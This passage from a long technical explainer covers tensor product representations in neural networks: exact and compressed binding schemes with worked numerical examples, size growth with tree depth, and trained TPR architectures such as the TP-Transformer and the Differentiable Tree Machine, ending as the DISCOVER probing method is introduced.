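The part in brackets is the TPR of the right subtree, (b c). The whole tree is therefore a TPR with only two fillers, its left and right subtrees, and either can be extracted by ordinary unbinding.

The overlapping role vectors from the two-letter example can show this in numbers. Let left be r<sub>0</sub> = (1, 0) and right be r<sub>1</sub> = (0.6, 0.8), with unbinding vectors u<sub>0</sub> = (1, −0.75) and u<sub>1</sub> = (0, 1.25). The symbols are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). Symbols at different depths have products of different sizes, so the tree's vector has a separate block of numbers for each depth:

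```
(b c)    =  b ⊗ r0  +  c ⊗ r1  =  [ 0.6  0.8 ]
                                  [ 1.6  0.8 ]

depth 1  =  a ⊗ r0      =  [ 1  0 ]
                           [ 0  0 ]

depth 2  =  (b c) ⊗ r1  =  [ 0.36  0.48 ]   [ 0.48  0.64 ]
                           [ 0.96  0.48 ]   [ 1.28  0.64 ]
```

The depth-2 block contains the matrix for (b c) twice, once multiplied by 0.6 and once by 0.8. Unbinding with u<sub>1</sub> extracts the right subtree. It multiplies the first copy by 0 and the second by 1.25, then adds them, which gives the matrix for (b c) exactly. It also removes a by turning the depth-1 block into zeros. Unbinding with u<sub>0</sub> removes (b c) instead, because the first copy minus 0.75 times the second is zero everywhere, and the depth-1 block gives (1, 0), which is a.

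A matrix is a second-order tensor because picking out one of its numbers takes two indices, a row and a column. The depth-2 block takes three, so it is a third-order tensor, like the code for the vowel in "weed". Higher-order tensors are also useful for structures other than trees. James McClelland and Alan Kawamoto's model assigns nouns to roles such as loves-agent and break-patient. Smolensky analyses each role as a verb combined with a general role, so a noun's binding is noun ⊗ verb ⊗ role.

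This resolves the case Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. The representation of "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" now contains Mary ⊗ loves ⊗ patient, while that of "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" contains Mary ⊗ hates ⊗ patient. But if Bill loves someone too, the representation doesn't record which lover goes with which beloved. A tree that joins the two clauses avoids this problem because each of the four names has a different path.

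Smolensky also considered describing a structure by the relations between its parts, such as "a is to the left of b", instead of by fillers and roles. He showed that both descriptions lead to the same vectors. In this example, a fills the role "left of b", which is made up of the relation and b. The binding is therefore a product of three vectors, one each for a, b and the relation.

### How fast the vectors grow

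If a filler has n numbers and a branch role has m, the block for depth d has n × m<sup>d</sup> numbers. Each additional level multiplies the size by m. With fillers of 100 numbers, the deepest block has the following size:

| Depth | Branch roles of 2 numbers | Branch roles of 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 10 million |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1 trillion |
| 20 | about 105 million | 10<sup>22</sup> |

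Nearly all of the ten million numbers at depth 5 are unnecessary, because role vectors with ten numbers each leave room for ten independent branches at every node, and a binary tree has only two. For a binary tree, the smallest role vectors that allow exact unbinding have two numbers each.

With these smallest roles, a TPR is exactly as large as a set of registers. A binary tree has 32 possible tips at depth 5, so a register of 100 units for each tip would also take 3,200 units. Legendre and colleagues acknowledged that their distributed roles saved no units over a purely local code, and that exact representation of deeply embedded structure "does not come cheap". Their simulation used symbols of three numbers and trees up to four levels deep. By their formula, 3 × (2<sup>D+1</sup> − 1) units for all depths up to D, that takes 93 units.

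The vectors are large because they reserve space for every position that some tree might use. A list of 21 words, stored as nested pairs, reaches depth 20 and fills only 21 positions, but the vector's block for depth 20 has room for more than a million symbols.

The best-known objection on these grounds comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he assumed that each filler takes ten units, enough to distinguish 1,024 symbols, and each role takes three. He calculated that a tree with five levels of embedding would need (10 × 3)<sup>5</sup> = 24,300,000 units, which he called "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) repeats the figure as roughly 10<sup>7</sup>.

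Marcus's calculation is wrong because it multiplies by the filler's ten units at every level. A symbol five levels down has one filler and a path of five roles, so its block needs 10 × 3<sup>5</sup> = 2,430 units, one ten-thousandth of Marcus's total. All the levels together need 3,640 units. A few lines earlier, Marcus himself describes building a tree by multiplying a subtree's vector only by the code for its branch, which gives the smaller number.

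Marcus's general point still holds after the correction, because growth is still exponential. With his fillers and roles, the deepest block exceeds 24 million units at the fourteenth level. Marcus also considered keeping the number of units fixed, in which case the representation would gradually get worse as structures became more complex. Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata had suggested in 1992 that this might correspond to the trouble people have with complex structures. Marcus replied that nobody had yet shown that the representation gets worse in the same way as people's performance.

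### Storing more than the vector has room for

Smolensky called the gradual decline "graceful saturation." In his 1990 article, he calculated how quickly it sets in for strings of any length in a network of fixed size, where the role vector for each position is a random unit vector of N numbers.

Saturation is gradual because random vectors with many numbers are nearly orthogonal. Smolensky gives a rough argument for how nearly. Suppose that N role vectors are exactly orthogonal and a further one has to be equally close to all of them. Its inner product with each is then 1/√N, or 0.1 for N = 100. For random vectors, the expected size of the overlap is approximately

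√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

With N = 101 this is 0.08. When a network looks up a letter by multiplying by its role vector, every other letter in the string therefore leaks into the answer at about 8% strength. If all the leaks pushed in the same direction, they would together be as strong as the correct letter once the string had

n = 1 + √(π(N − 1) / 2)

letters, which is 13.5 for N = 101. Since n grows with the square root of N, storing twice as many letters takes about four times as many role units.

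The estimate is very pessimistic, as Smolensky noted, because it adds up the absolute values of the leaks. About half of the leaks are negative, so they mostly cancel. With random signs, the total leak is typically about √((n − 1)/N) times as strong as the correct letter. That ratio is 0.36 for a string of 14 letters and reaches 1 at 102 letters. Up to 101 random role vectors are also almost certain to be linearly independent, so exact unbinding would remove the leakage.

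Tolerating some leakage helps even more with trees. The number of possible positions in a tree doubles with every level, but only as many are filled as there are words. Haley and Smolensky encoded parse trees, which describe the grammar of sentences, in vectors of 30,000 numbers and recovered them with an error below 1%. Earlier invertible methods would have needed 8.6 × 10<sup>57</sup> numbers. Vectors that large are needed to read every possible tree exactly, but a network can use far smaller ones if it only has to read the trees it encounters and can make occasional mistakes.

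### Binding without growth

Another way to save space is to shrink each binding as soon as it is made. Tony Plate also wanted a structure's vector to be the same size as the vectors of its parts, so that it could be part of a larger structure without a separate block for each depth. Hinton had proposed such "reduced descriptions" but had not specified an operation to produce them. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) used circular convolution, which turns two vectors of n numbers into one vector of the same length.

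Take the filler f = (1, 2, 3) and the role r = (3, 1, 0). Their tensor product has nine numbers, and circular convolution adds them up in three groups of three, along diagonals that continue on the opposite side when they reach an edge:

```
f ⊗ r  =  [ 3  1  0 ]      first number:   3 + 0 + 3  =   6
          [ 6  2  0 ]      second number:  1 + 6 + 0  =   7
          [ 9  3  0 ]      third number:   0 + 2 + 9  =  11
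```

The binding is (6, 7, 11). To get the filler back, Plate used circular correlation, which multiplies the binding by the role in three alignments:

- 3 × 6 + 1 × 7 + 0 × 11 = 25
- 3 × 7 + 1 × 11 + 0 × 6 = 32
- 3 × 11 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 7 = 39

Dividing by 10, the squared length of r, gives (2.5, 3.2, 3.9). The numbers are in the right order, but they should be (1, 2, 3).

Plate's method therefore needs a clean-up memory, a separate store of every vector that could be a correct answer. The memory compares the distorted vector with each stored vector and returns the closest. Suppose it stores (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), which have the same length. Their inner products with the distorted vector (2.5, 3.2, 3.9) are 20.6 and 17.8, so the memory correctly returns (1, 2, 3).

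Three numbers are far too few for this to work reliably. Plate's vectors typically have hundreds or thousands of numbers (n), drawn at random with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n. The distortion then behaves like random noise, which interferes less with comparisons to stored vectors as n grows. Several bindings can share one vector because it has to contain only enough information to recognize each item, not to reconstruct it. In Plate's example there are 1,024 possible items, so identifying one takes 10 bits and identifying the six items in three pairs takes slightly less than 60. A vector of 512 numbers stores the three pairs comfortably. Plate admitted that this is inefficient, but the vector does not grow with the depth of the structure.

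Other researchers found different operations that keep the size fixed, and the whole family is called vector symbolic architectures (VSAs). Smolensky had already described a network by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton as a tensor product that keeps only the diagonal units. For two vectors, the diagonal contains the product of their first numbers, the product of their second numbers, and so on. In the 1990s, Ross Gayler used this number-by-number product for binding in his scheme. With vectors of 1s and −1s, multiplying by the role a second time recovers the filler exactly, because each number in the role multiplied by itself is 1. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes do the same with 0s and 1s. They bind with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and combine several bindings by a majority vote on each bit.

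### What compression throws away

All of these binding operations are linear compressions of the tensor product. In the three-number example, each number in the binding is the sum of three of the nine products, so a fixed matrix C with three rows and nine columns, made up of 0s and 1s, turns the tensor product into the convolution. The matrix can be applied before or after adding up the bindings of a structure:

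C(f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>) + C(f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub>) = C(f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub>)

A holographic reduced representation is a TPR multiplied by a fixed matrix. In Gayler's scheme, the matrix keeps only the TPR's diagonal entries. Kanerva's scheme also fits this description, except for its majority vote, which is not linear. Researchers who look for TPRs in trained networks also allow the TPR to be multiplied by a fixed matrix, so they cannot tell from a good fit which of these schemes a network uses.

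For vectors of 500 numbers, C reduces 250,000 products to 500 sums, so many different TPRs end up as the same vector. Circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so f ⊗ r and r ⊗ f become identical. This causes a problem for trees if the role of a path is the convolution of its branches. Then r<sub>0</sub> with r<sub>1</sub> equals r<sub>1</sub> with r<sub>0</sub>, and the symbol a has the same binding in ((x a) y) and (x (a y)), although it is on the right of the left branch in the first and on the left of the right branch in the second. Multiplying number by number has the same problem. Worse, if the numbers are 1s and −1s, two left branches cancel, so a symbol at r<sub>00</sub> would look like a symbol at the top of the tree. To avoid these problems, designers can use different role vectors at each level, or shuffle the numbers in a fixed way before each binding, as Gayler's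 scheme allows.

VSAs also lose exactness when several bindings share a vector. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) point out that many VSAs can recover the filler exactly from a single binding, but each additional binding adds noise to the answer. They calculate that with 1,000 bindings in a vector of 128 numbers, the signal is 0.36 times as strong as the noise.

Better-chosen vectors would hardly help, because random vectors are already close to the best possible. Pence and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a theorem that limits how close to orthogonal a set of vectors can be when there are more vectors than dimensions. For 1,000 vectors of 128 numbers, the root-mean-square inner product must be at least 0.083, and for random vectors it is 0.088.

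### Proposals from 2026

Pence and colleagues accept that some noise is unavoidable and try to keep it small without letting the vector grow with depth. Their method, Orthogonal Subspace Carving, represents each filler as a set of p vectors of d numbers, and each chain of roles, called a context, as a set of directions in the same d-dimensional space. To bind a filler to a context, the method removes the part of each vector that lies along the context's directions, rescales the remainder to length 1 and takes the tensor product of the p results. Deeper positions add directions to the context, but the binding always has d<sup>p</sup> numbers.

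The removed parts are lost, so no operation can extract the filler. A network can only test candidates by binding each symbol in its vocabulary to the context, taking the inner product with the memory and choosing the symbol with the highest score. Pence and colleagues argue that this loses very little, since systems that do unbind usually compare the result with a vocabulary anyway. A stored symbol scores 1 on average, and K − 1 other bindings of independent random fillers add noise with a standard deviation of √((K − 1)/d<sup>p</sup>). For 1,000 bindings with d = 128, the standard deviation is 0.25 when p is 2 and 0.02 when p is 3.

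The formula does not cover the same symbol in two different contexts, which is the case that matters most for binding. Removing a few directions out of 128 changes a vector only slightly. If each context removes k random directions, the definitions imply that a symbol stored in one context scores about (1 − k/d)<sup>p</sup> when tested in another. With d = 128, k = 5 and p = 3, this is 0.89. So if the memory contains "dogs" as the subject and "cats" as the object, "dogs" scores only slightly higher than "cats" when tested as the subject. The difference would be larger if contexts removed a larger share of the directions or fillers were made of more vectors.

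The paper's comparison with TPRs also overstates the new method's advantage. It is based on roles of 128 numbers each, which give a TPR for trees of depth 5 a size of about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> numbers. If branch roles had two numbers each, the deepest block would need 128 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 4,096 numbers. Storing 1,000 such trees in one memory, each with its own independent role, would take about 4 million numbers at that depth. This is about twice the 2.1 million that the new method uses with p = 3, but the TPR would allow exact recovery.

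Chuma and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a representation that cannot be taken apart exactly "was never composed; it was mixed". They propose a binding operation on strings of bits that has an exact inverse. It shifts the filler's bits and combines them with the role's bits by exclusive or. For example, if we replace their more elaborate shift with a circular shift of one place to the left, the filler 0011 becomes 0110, and combining it with the role 1010 gives 1100. Combining 1100 with the role again gives 0110, and reversing the shift recovers 0011. Because only the filler is shifted, exchanging filler and role gives a different result, whereas circular convolution gives the same result in either order.

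A whole structure may not be exactly recoverable even when each binding has an exact inverse. Two arbitrary fillers of L bits each can form 2<sup>2L</sup> pairs, but a string of L bits has only 2<sup>L</sup> possible values, so no method can store every pair in L bits and recover both fillers. Chuma and colleagues report a limit of this kind, which appears as collisions between blocks of their memory. The limit is much less severe with a fixed vocabulary, because identifying one of 1,024 words takes only 10 bits, however long the word's vector is. A vector of fixed size can then represent structures exactly up to a certain size, but it cannot do so for unlimited nesting.

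## What happened when tensor products were built into neural networks?

In Smolensky's original method, a designer chooses both the roles and the vectors. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory by mapping inference in predicate logic to computation over TPRs. Its examples came from bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. From 2017 on, several groups built networks that learn the vectors, and often the roles, from data.

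### From a formula to a trainable layer

A trainable TPR layer uses one set of weights to compute a filler vector f from its input and another to compute a role vector r, then multiplies them to form the binding f ⊗ r. A later part of the network computes a vector u and uses it to unbind the filler. The result is f (r · u), which changes smoothly with all three vectors. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can therefore calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the error in the final answer. Training makes r · u larger if the answer depends on this filler and moves it towards 0 if the filler only interferes, so nobody has to specify what any role is for.

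Some of these networks compute role vectors directly, so a role can be any vector. Others learn a small dictionary of role vectors, compute a weight for each entry, and use the weighted sum as the role. This is called soft selection. If one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the network has in effect picked a single role from the dictionary. A hard choice would give gradient descent no useful gradient, since a small change in the weights would usually leave the choice the same.

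### Readable roles in question answering

In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) used dictionaries for both fillers and roles. They replaced one of the recurrent layers in BiDAF, a strong question-answering system. For each word, the new layer soft-selects one of 100 fillers and one of 20 roles, and outputs the tensor product of their vectors. An extra term in the training objective rewards selections that are close to all-or-nothing. The layer does not add these tensor products up into a TPR of the sentence.

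The new network was tested on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. It gave exactly the right stretch for 66.6% of the test questions, compared with 67.1% for BiDAF, and for 63.8% of the validation questions, compared with 62.8% for BiDAF.

The main aim was a network that people could interpret, and some of the roles matched grammatical categories even though the training data had no grammatical labels. Of the words that strongly activated role 9, 96% were determiners such as "the" and "a". Role 6 separated subjects from objects. It was highly active for 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only one of 27 occurrences of "him" and none of the 34 of "them". Other matches were less close. Most words in role 17 were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs took that role. Some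 of the symbols had no recognizable meaning.

The symbols could also explain a mistake. When asked what type of TV show *Doctor Who* is, the network answered "Time Lord". It had given "Who" the symbol it normally used for the question word, and "Time Lord" would be a sensible answer to a question about who someone is.

Palangi and colleagues concluded that a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. However, they interpreted one network and compared the accuracy of a different one with BiDAF's. The network in that comparison used 600 symbols and 100 roles, and it also had the gates of a standard recurrent network.

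### A memory for short stories

In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) used a TPR as the whole working memory of a recurrent network. The network reads a bAbI story one sentence at a time and then answers a question about it. Its memory F is a third-order tensor that starts at zero and stores facts as products of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen.

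To encode a sentence, the network multiplies each word's vector number by number with a learned vector for its position, and adds up the results. This sum is already a compressed TPR that keeps only the diagonal of each tensor product. Five small networks then turn it into two entity vectors, e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, and three relation vectors, r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>.

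Let F(e, r) be the result of unbinding the memory with an entity and a relation. Before storing anything, the network looks up what the memory already holds in the three places that it is about to change:

- w = F(e<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>)
- m = F(e<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>)
- b = F(e<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>)

It then adds three products to the memory:

- write: e<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> ⊗ (e<sub>2</sub> − w)
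- move: e<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> ⊗ (w − m)
- backlink: e<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>3</sub> ⊗ (e<sub>1</sub> − b)

Suppose the story is "Mary went to the kitchen. Mary went to the garden." In an idealized version, all vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and the relations mean "is at", "was at" and "contains". After the first sentence, the memory holds Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen and kitchen ⊗ contains ⊗ Mary. At the second sentence, the lookup w returns the kitchen. The write operation adds Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ (garden − kitchen), which replaces the old location with the new one. The move operation stores the kitchen as Mary's previous location, and the backlink records that the garden contains Mary. None of the three operations removes kitchen ⊗ contains ⊗ Mary, so the network has to learn not to rely on this old link.

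The write operation again uses the delta rule, but it replaces the old fact completely only if the product of the squared lengths of e<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>1</sub> is 1. If the product were 0.5, the memory would then return a vector halfway between kitchen and garden. The architecture does not fix these lengths, so the network has to learn suitable ones during training.

To answer a question, further small networks compute an entity n and three relations l<sub>1</sub>, l<sub>2</sub> and l<sub>3</sub> from it. These are the learned unbinding vectors. The network takes three steps through the memory, each starting from the result of the last:

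- i<sub>1</sub> = F(n, l<sub>1</sub>)
- i<sub>2</sub> = F(i<sub>1</sub>, l<sub>2</sub>)
- i<sub>3</sub> = F(i<sub>2</sub>, l<sub>3</sub>)

After each step, the network rescales the result to a standard range. It then adds the three results, and a final matrix turns the sum into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If Mary is in the garden holding the milk, answering "Where is the milk?" takes two steps, from the milk to Mary and from Mary to the garden. The network is trained only on the error in its final answer.

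A single network trained on all 20 tasks answered 1.3% of the questions incorrectly on average. The best earlier system, a version of DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer, had an error rate of 6.4%. The comparison slightly favours the new network, because its input was already divided into sentences, while the Differentiable Neural Computer reads word by word. Training was not always reliable. When Schlag and Schmidhuber trained a separate network for each task, some runs on task 19 reached perfect accuracy and others got stuck, so the average error was 12.6%.

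They also tested whether the network learned about entities and relations separately. They added five new names to eight of the tasks, but some names appeared in the training stories of only one, two, four or six tasks. The network was still highly accurate on combinations of name and task missing from its training data. With the write operation alone, it solved 12 of the 20 tasks, including some for which a person would probably want the other two operations.

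Researchers still use memories of this type. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) presents one, along with StepGame, a benchmark of multi-step spatial reasoning. Transformers with linear attention also write to a memory by adding products of vectors.

### Roles inside the transformer

In a transformer, each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares a token with the other tokens and returns a weighted average of vectors from the ones that match. The TP-Transformer, which Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, treats this average as a filler. Each head also computes a role vector from the token that is doing the looking. The layer's output is

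Σ<sub>h</sub> W<sub>h</sub> (v<sub>h</sub> ⊙ r<sub>h</sub>)

plus a constant vector, where v<sub>h</sub> is the filler that head h found, r<sub>h</sub> is the role, ⊙ is the number-by-number product and W<sub>h</sub> is a learned matrix.

Schlag and colleagues argue that ordinary attention has a binding problem. Suppose that, in one layer processing the expression (a/b)/(c/d), a attends to b and c attends to d. The vector at a becomes a + T(b) and the vector at c becomes c + T(d), where T is a fixed linear map. If a token in the next layer attends equally to both, it receives a transformed version of their average, (a + c + T(b) + T(d))/2. It would receive the same vector for (a/d)/(c/b), where a attends to d and c attends to b. With role vectors, T(b) is multiplied by a role computed from a, and T(d) by one computed from c, so the two expressions get different vectors. The argument applies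 to a simplified transformer with one head per layer and only attention. A real transformer also has more heads and nonlinear layers, which could produce different vectors for the two expressions.

They compared the two designs on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 types of problem, from arithmetic to calculus. The last two columns show accuracy on new problems like those in training and on problems meant to go beyond them.

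| Network | Weights | Similar problems | Beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The full-sized TP-Transformer set a new record, but part of its lead may come from its extra weights. The version closest in size to the ordinary transformer was only one point better on problems similar to those in training and one point worse on the others. The smallest version is better evidence for the method because it roughly matched the ordinary transformer with a third fewer weights.

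The roles in one head also made some mathematical sense. Schlag and colleagues sorted its role vectors into 20 clusters and found separate clusters for digits in numerators and in denominators. When one fraction was divided by another, the numerator and denominator clusters were swapped for the second fraction. This fits the usual method of turning the second fraction upside down and multiplying.

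In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) gave the TP-Transformer a dictionary of 50 roles at each layer and trained it to summarize texts. More than 90% of the model's selections gave a single role a weight above 0.98, so it usually picked one role instead of blending several. The scores below are for ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

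| Texts | Transformer | TP-Transformer, free roles | TP-Transformer, role dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 34.5 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| WikiHow instructions | 35.9 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Scientific papers | 38.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 41.2 | 40.7 | 41.0 |

The version with free roles, which had done well on mathematics, was the worst of the three on every dataset. So whether a TPR layer helps depends on how the network produces its roles, and the better method can differ between tasks.

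Jiang and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries from the ordinary transformer and the dictionary version. For WikiHow, people preferred the dictionary version in 59 cases and the ordinary one in 43, with 18 undecided. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven if people had no preference. The split for BBC news was closer, at 52 to 48.

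In work on images, the 2024 paper on soft tensor products relaxed the method in another way, by letting the network produce vectors that are only close to a TPR.

### A machine that operates on trees

All these networks build TPRs, but they mostly learn how to use them during training. The Differentiable Tree Machine, described in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023), also has built-in operations. It stores trees as TPRs and can change them only with three linear maps, which take the left subtree, take the right subtree or join two trees. A transformer chooses which operations to use and which trees to apply them to.

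At each step, the machine carries out all three operations and blends the results:

O = w<sub>L</sub> left(T<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>R</sub> right(T<sub>2</sub>) + w<sub>J</sub> (join(T<sub>3</sub>, T<sub>4</sub>) + s ⊗ r<sub>ε</sub>)

The transformer computes the weights w<sub>L</sub>, w<sub>R</sub> and w<sub>J</sub>, which add up to 1. Each of the trees T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>4</sub> is a weighted average of the trees in memory. The last term puts a new symbol s at the top of the joined tree, because these trees can have symbols at their branching points as well as their tips. The machine stores the result of each step in memory and outputs the final one as its answer.

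Early in training, the machine works with mixtures of trees that no symbolic program could produce. As training continues, the weights approach 0 or 1, and the steps can be read as an ordinary program. When Soulos and colleagues forced the machine to make discrete choices from the start, its accuracy fell below 10%.

They trained the machine on 10,000 examples of tasks such as turning the syntax tree of an active sentence into a tree for its logical form. One test used adjectives absent from the training data, and another used longer strings of adjectives, which put words in new positions. On three of the four tasks, the machine scored 100% on both tests. An ordinary transformer scored 0% on both, and the best of the other networks reached 19%. On the fourth task, carrying out a coded sequence of one to four subtree operations, the machine scored 94% and 93%, while the other networks scored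 at most 66% and 74%.

The machine handles the new adjectives easily because its operations change only the roles. An ordinary network has to generate each output word from a learned vocabulary, and its training never rewards it for generating a word that is not in the training data.

The machine's ability to handle new structures came mostly from operations that its designers had supplied. In one experiment, it kept its TPRs but had to learn the matrices for the three operations. It still scored 99% on new adjectives, but its score on new structures dropped from 100% to 35%. Representing trees as TPRs was therefore not enough for it to handle unfamiliar trees.

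The machine learned to use its operations in a way that nobody had programmed. To turn a logical form into a passive sentence, it had to insert the words "was" and "by", but none of the operations seems able to add a word on its own. It got an empty tree by taking a subtree that did not exist, then joined two empty trees under the new word.

### Making the tree machine cheaper

The original machine had 72 million weights and needed a fixed amount of memory for every tree, however few symbols the tree contained. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, reduced it to about one million weights. Most of that reduction came from using fewer weights to summarize each tree for the transformer. They also gave every role a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the machine stores only the filled positions.

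Each position then has a number, which is its path in binary with an extra 1 in front. For example, b in the tree (a (b c)) has the number 101. The machine can take a subtree by selecting the positions in it and deleting their final digit, without any matrix multiplication. But these roles amount to registers. As Soulos and colleagues acknowledge, they give up the similarity between positions that was one of the reasons for designing TPRs.

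The sparse machine can also work with plain sequences. The table shows its results on three tasks: translating programs between programming languages, turning commands into sequences of actions (SCAN), and turning questions into database queries (GeoQuery). The first two columns of scores give the best of five training runs.

| Test | Transformer, best | Sparse machine, best | Sparse machine, average |
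|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a new variable name | 3% | 61% | 43% |
| SCAN, new word | 0% | 99% | 80% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 7% | 75% | 34% |
| SCAN, new template | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| SCAN, most unfamiliar combinations | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary test | 88% | 73% | 68% |
| GeoQuery, new template | 79% | 20% | 16% |

The machine still has a large advantage with new words, but not in general. It did worse than the transformer on GeoQuery, the only one of these tasks with questions in natural language. That task has only about 500 training examples, which makes it hard for any network trained from scratch. The averages show that success also depended heavily on the random starting point. On longer SCAN sequences, even the best run needed a parser to supply the tree structure of the correct outputs during training, and it scored 6% without one.

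### Why language models do without these layers

Most large language models with public designs are variations on the standard transformer, without explicit TPR layers. The experiments suggest several reasons why engineers might have left them out, but can't show which ones influenced the companies.

The best-supported reason is that full tensor products take too much computation and memory. Schlag and colleagues wanted to use the full tensor product but found it infeasible. Their attention heads work with vectors of 64 numbers, so each head would have returned 4,096 numbers instead of 64. The memory for bAbI stories has a similar problem, because training has to keep a copy of the tensor for every sentence. The original tree machine could not process even a single example at a time from the program-translation task, whose trees are up to 14 levels deep. With fillers of 64 numbers, a full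 TPR for a tree of that depth has about two million numbers.

Developers also ignore the versions that need less computation, and the amount of computation doesn't explain why. Number-by-number multiplication adds little, and Schlag and colleagues note that it resembles the gates that neural networks have used for decades.

Having to specify the structure in advance is a well-documented obstacle for the tree machine, which works with binary trees and performed much worse when it had to learn the operations or do without a parser. The objection is weaker for the other networks, because Palangi and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues fixed only the number of roles and let training determine what the roles were for. But the summarization results suggest that a developer would still need a way to produce roles that suits every task a language model performs.

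Another possible reason is that the gains shrink as networks and datasets grow. This is plausible because an explicit layer has less to add if large networks develop similar structure by themselves, as McCoy and colleagues found. But none of these experiments tested it directly. The largest TP-Transformer had 49 million weights, and Soulos and colleagues excluded large pretrained models in order to study the architecture itself. A direct test would train both kinds of network at several sizes and see whether the gap between them closes. The existing results show only that the gains were already small for a transformer of ordinary size, at about one point on the Mathematics Dataset and between −0.2 and 1.4 points in summarization.

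### The case for building structure in

In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) argue that intelligence depends on two principles, continuity and compositionality, and that more data and computing power alone do not explain the progress of AI. Continuity lets a network apply what it has learned about "lock" to "fasten", because the two words have similar vectors. Compositionality lets a system understand "lockable" from "lock" and "-able". Early neural networks had only continuity, and symbolic programs had only compositionality. Smolensky and colleagues reject joining a symbolic module to a neural one because, in their view, the same mental representations often have to obey both principles.

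They see the transformer as evidence for their view. They attribute much of its success to the graph that its attention heads form by connecting tokens. But they consider it a limited first generation, because the graph only directs the flow of information within a layer. Later layers receive that information but no explicit record of the connections. The TP-Transformer's role vectors are one way to keep such a record.

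To support this, they trained three networks to copy sequences of five digits: a recurrent network, a transformer and a transformer with TPRs. In the training data, 1 never appeared in first position, 2 never appeared in second position, and so on, so copying sequences with these pairings required the networks to combine a familiar digit with a familiar position for the first time. The more structure a network had, the better it did with little data, both on these sequences and on ordinary ones, but with enough data all three learned to copy the ordinary sequences perfectly.

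That last result makes it harder to generalize from small experiments to large language models, which train on enormous amounts of text. The success of these models in language, mathematics and programming shows that strong performance in these areas does not require explicit TPR layers. Such layers may still help a network learn from less data and make it easier to understand. The results from the smallest TP-Transformer and the readable roles in question answering give some support to this narrower claim.

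## How can we test whether a trained network represents structure this way?

The designers of the networks in the previous section built tensor products into them. Ordinary recurrent networks and transformers have no built-in tensor products. Their hidden states look like arbitrary lists of numbers, but could still be TPRs in unfamiliar coordinates. The DISCOVER method tests this by rebuilding the hidden states from a TPR formula and checking whether the network still works with the rebuilt states. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* introduced the method under the name Tensor Product Decomposition Network, and McCoy and colleagues later applied it to many more kinds of network.

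### How DISCOVER works

Take a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns the list Q M Z into a hidden state of 64 numbers, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. DISCOVER then takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and record the hidden state that its encoder produces for each of many lists.
2. Choose a role scheme. With left-to-right positions, Q M Z becomes the pairs Q-in-first, M-in-second and Z-in-third.
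3. Fit the formula W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b to the recorded hidden states. Gradient descent adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the offset b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's, measured by the mean squared difference.
4. Compute the formula's vectors for new lists, give them to the network's own decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

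The last step gives the substitution accuracy. The decoder keeps the weights it learned with its original encoder, so it cannot have adapted to the formula. The squared difference from step 3 is harder to interpret, because an error of a given size may be harmless or may destroy the information the decoder needs.

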